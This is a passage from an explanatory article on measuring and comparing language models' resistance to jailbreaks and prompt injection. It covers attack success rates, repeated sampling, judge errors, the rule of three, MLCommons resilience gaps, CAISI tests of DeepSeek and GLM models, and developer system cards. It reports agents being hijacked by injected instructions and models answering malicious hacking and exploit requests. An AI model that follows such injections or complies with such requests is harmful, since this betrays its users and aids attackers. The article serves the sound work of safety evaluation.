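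Attackers can also change the mix of attacks a model faces. A user who wants forbidden content can try one jailbreak after another, so the jailbreak that works best on each model matters more than the average one. Someone who hides instructions in emails usually can't switch to jailbreaks, because they aren't the one talking to the model. It therefore makes sense to compare models on the most effective attacks of each kind, weighting each kind by how often it occurs and how much harm it does.

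### What makes two success rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. For a comparison to be meaningful, they say, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

To define the quantity being compared, a tester needs a threat model that specifies what counts as a successful attack, which harmful goals attackers have and how common each is, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. The tester also has to decide how to combine the results of repeated attempts.

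One of their examples concerns two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B. An earlier study reported a success rate of 89% for a method called generation exploitation and 31% for GCG. But for each request, it sampled 392 responses with generation exploitation and scored the most promising one, while it sampled only one response with GCG. A request that gets a harmful response 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries.

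Repeating a request can often work without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times, at a setting that makes responses very random, and got at least one successful response to 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison, the best jailbreak succeeded 88% of the time on the same model with about as many tries, though with a different judge.

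The number of attempts can also change which of two models looks safer. Suppose every request has a 5% chance of breaking model X on each try, while 10% of requests always break model Y and the rest never do. With one try per request, X looks safer, at 5% against 10%. With ten tries, X's rate rises to 40% and Y's stays at 10%.

Claude Opus 4.5's measured vulnerability depends heavily on how it is tested. In a Gray Swan test, strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate within 100 attempts would have been about 99%. In the Arena, the same model's rate was 0.5%, partly because that figure includes every weak attempt and most attacks also had to stay hidden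 from the user.

A test may also include requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as forbidden political activity. They found only one for which any answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the others isn't necessarily less safe.

Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If *t* is the true success rate, *c* the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful, then on average

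measured rate = ct + f(1 − t).

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models. On the first, the judge counts 90% of successful attacks (*c*) and 30% of failed ones (*f*) as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it counts 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet the second looks clearly safer. Something similar happened with Claude 2.1. Judges often mistook one of its characteristic safe responses for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

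### What a test without a single success can prove

When no attack in a test succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. If each of *n* independent attempts has a probability *p* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. AdvBench, a popular test, has 520 prompts. If all 520 attempts fail, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.57%.

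Kaur argues that testing a model with 520 attempts gives good evidence about common failures but not rare ones. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would almost certainly fail at least once in 520 attempts, but a model with a true rate of 0.1% would have no failures 59% of the time.

Comparing two models' failure rates usually takes far more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%. With 520 prompts each, the chance is about 23%. Comparing developers' methods is even harder, because each model is only one outcome of a method. When Chang and colleagues used one model per data recipe, they ranked two recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time.

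The rule of three also assumes independent attempts, but prompts built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If the prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

The rule does not apply to an adaptive attacker, because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. Kaur counts an expert's entire campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 attempts. By the exact formula, one failed campaign rules out only a success rate above 95% for campaigns of that kind. Five separate failed campaigns rule out a rate above 45%.

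A failed campaign can be strong evidence that a model is safe if the campaign would probably have broken a less safe model. Suppose a campaign has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 10% chance of breaking a safe one. The campaign is nine times as likely to fail against the safe model, so a failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the chance of breaking the safe model were 85% instead of 10%, a failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5. Testers can estimate how often a campaign breaks an unsafe model by running it on a model they know to be vulnerable, but Kaur says that developers almost never publish the result.

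The same reasoning applies to the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Its experts broke every system in its 2025 report, so only the time they needed could distinguish one system from another.

### Why a small rise under attack isn't safety

Some benchmarks measure how much attacks increase a model's unsafe responses. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, both unchanged and rewritten with known jailbreaks. Across 11 jailbreaks, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, calls this 7.57-percentage-point increase the resilience gap.

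Three of the models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses to requests rewritten as jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may have recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused because of it. They may have misunderstood the rewritten requests, or answered in a disguised form that the judge failed to decode. Maple and colleagues can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

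The fall doesn't mean that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is hard to jailbreak. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI reports that a jailbreak shared on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, was highly effective on V4-Pro without any changes.

Even an accurate resilience gap doesn't measure safety, because it is only the difference between a model's rates of unsafe responses with and without an attack. A model that gives unsafe responses to 30% of requests in both cases has a gap of zero. A model whose rate rises from 1% to 10% under attack has a gap of nine percentage points, but it is safer than the first model in both cases.

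The MLCommons results for different harms show the same problem. Under attack, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. These changes differ by almost 18 percentage points, even though the rates under attack are only one point apart. MLCommons bases its jailbreak grades on the rate under attack, which is the better measure for someone who expects attacks.

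The rates themselves are also uncertain. Compared with human labels, the benchmark's automated judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge with them would flag at least 37.9% of all responses, about twice the 18.65% it reported. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than in the labelled sample, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the scores.

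### DeepSeek and GLM

In September 2025, NIST's AI centre, CAISI, found that DeepSeek's models did worse than American ones against both injections and jailbreaks (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

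R1-0528 did worse on both kinds of attack, so its average would be worse for any mix of the two. The gaps are also too large for modest judging errors to reverse. But the American figures are averages over several models, and the result covers only the attacks that CAISI used.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results for a newer Chinese model, an open one released in June 2026. Public injection attacks never hijacked it, even though CAISI chose the most effective of 31 for each model and task. An automated attacker that adapted its injections to each model did succeed, which testing with the public attacks alone would have missed. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these adapted attempts than other open models but fewer than the American closed models.

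The results also varied by type of request. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing programs to exploit software flaws, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI also measured how much of the requested detail each response contained. On the hacking requests, the best public jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. A success rate that counts only whether a model complies would not reflect this loss of detail, which may make an answer less harmful.

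Like Artificial Analysis, CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' safeguards on and the open models without added safeguards, so its results compare complete systems, not the models alone. Users can also remove an open model's refusals, so prompt-based tests show only its minimum risk of misuse.

### What developers publish about rival models

Developers usually release a system card, a document that describes safety tests, with each major model. Buyers can rarely use these cards to compare companies, because each company reports different things. The news site VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the setting, and showed how the rates changed over as many as 200 attempts. OpenAI published only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2. Google's figures for Gemini 3 showed only improvements over its earlier models.

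Meta publishes figures for protective tools that are separate from its models. According to another VentureBeat article, two of these tools together cut the success rate of injection attacks on a public benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. These figures don't measure how well Meta's models resist attacks without the tools.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, compare it with the company's own GPT-5.6. Anthropic has published direct comparisons with rivals, including the Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, in which attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies or from public leaderboards, though Anthropic ran some of the tests itself. Such figures are comparable only if the attacks, the number of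 attempts and the definition of success match.

Anthropic has found trade-offs like the one between A and B among its own models. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect injections, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but when acting as an agent it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

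Safeguards can also change which model looks safer. The Decoder reports that injections in a web browser never succeeded against Claude Opus 5 when Anthropic added two protective layers. Without them, the success rate was 3.7%, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5. A buyer who adds no protection would therefore have reason to prefer Sonnet 5 for browsing.

These comparisons go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, ten weeks after the card for the previous versions.

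### The case for a single score

Buyers choosing a model and regulators setting a minimum standard both have to weigh different kinds of attack against each other. A published score makes those weights visible, and if the testers fix the method in advance, developers can't advertise only their best result. If one model resists every kind of attack better than another, the score ranks it higher whatever the weights. Models also rank similarly on most styles of jailbreak, so an average across styles is quite informative for buyers.

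MLCommons turns its results into five grades, four of which depend on how a system compares with a reference model. For example, a system earns "very good" if its rate of unsafe responses is no more than half the reference model's. This approach reduces the effect of judging errors that all systems share, but a buyer who sees only the grade can't tell how often the system responds unsafely.

The top grade, "excellent", requires an unsafe response rate of 0.1% or less. One unsafe response to the 264 plain requests is a rate of about 0.4%, so a system can earn that grade in the test without attacks only if it gives no unsafe responses. But by the rule of three, zero unsafe responses to 264 independent requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1%, which is 11 times the threshold.

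A score should therefore come with the number of independent attempts and a range of plausible values. Testers should also state the model version, the safeguards in place, how many tries each attacker had, and whether the attacks adapted to the system. They should publish the judge's error rates separately for each model, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. How often the model refuses harmless requests also matters.

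Most importantly, testers should report the score with separate results for each kind of attack and the weights used to combine them. For models A and B, they could add that the ranking reverses when the share of jailbreaks among attacks crosses 37.5%. A buyer may not know the exact mix of attacks a product will face, but may well know whether jailbreaks will make up more or less than that share.
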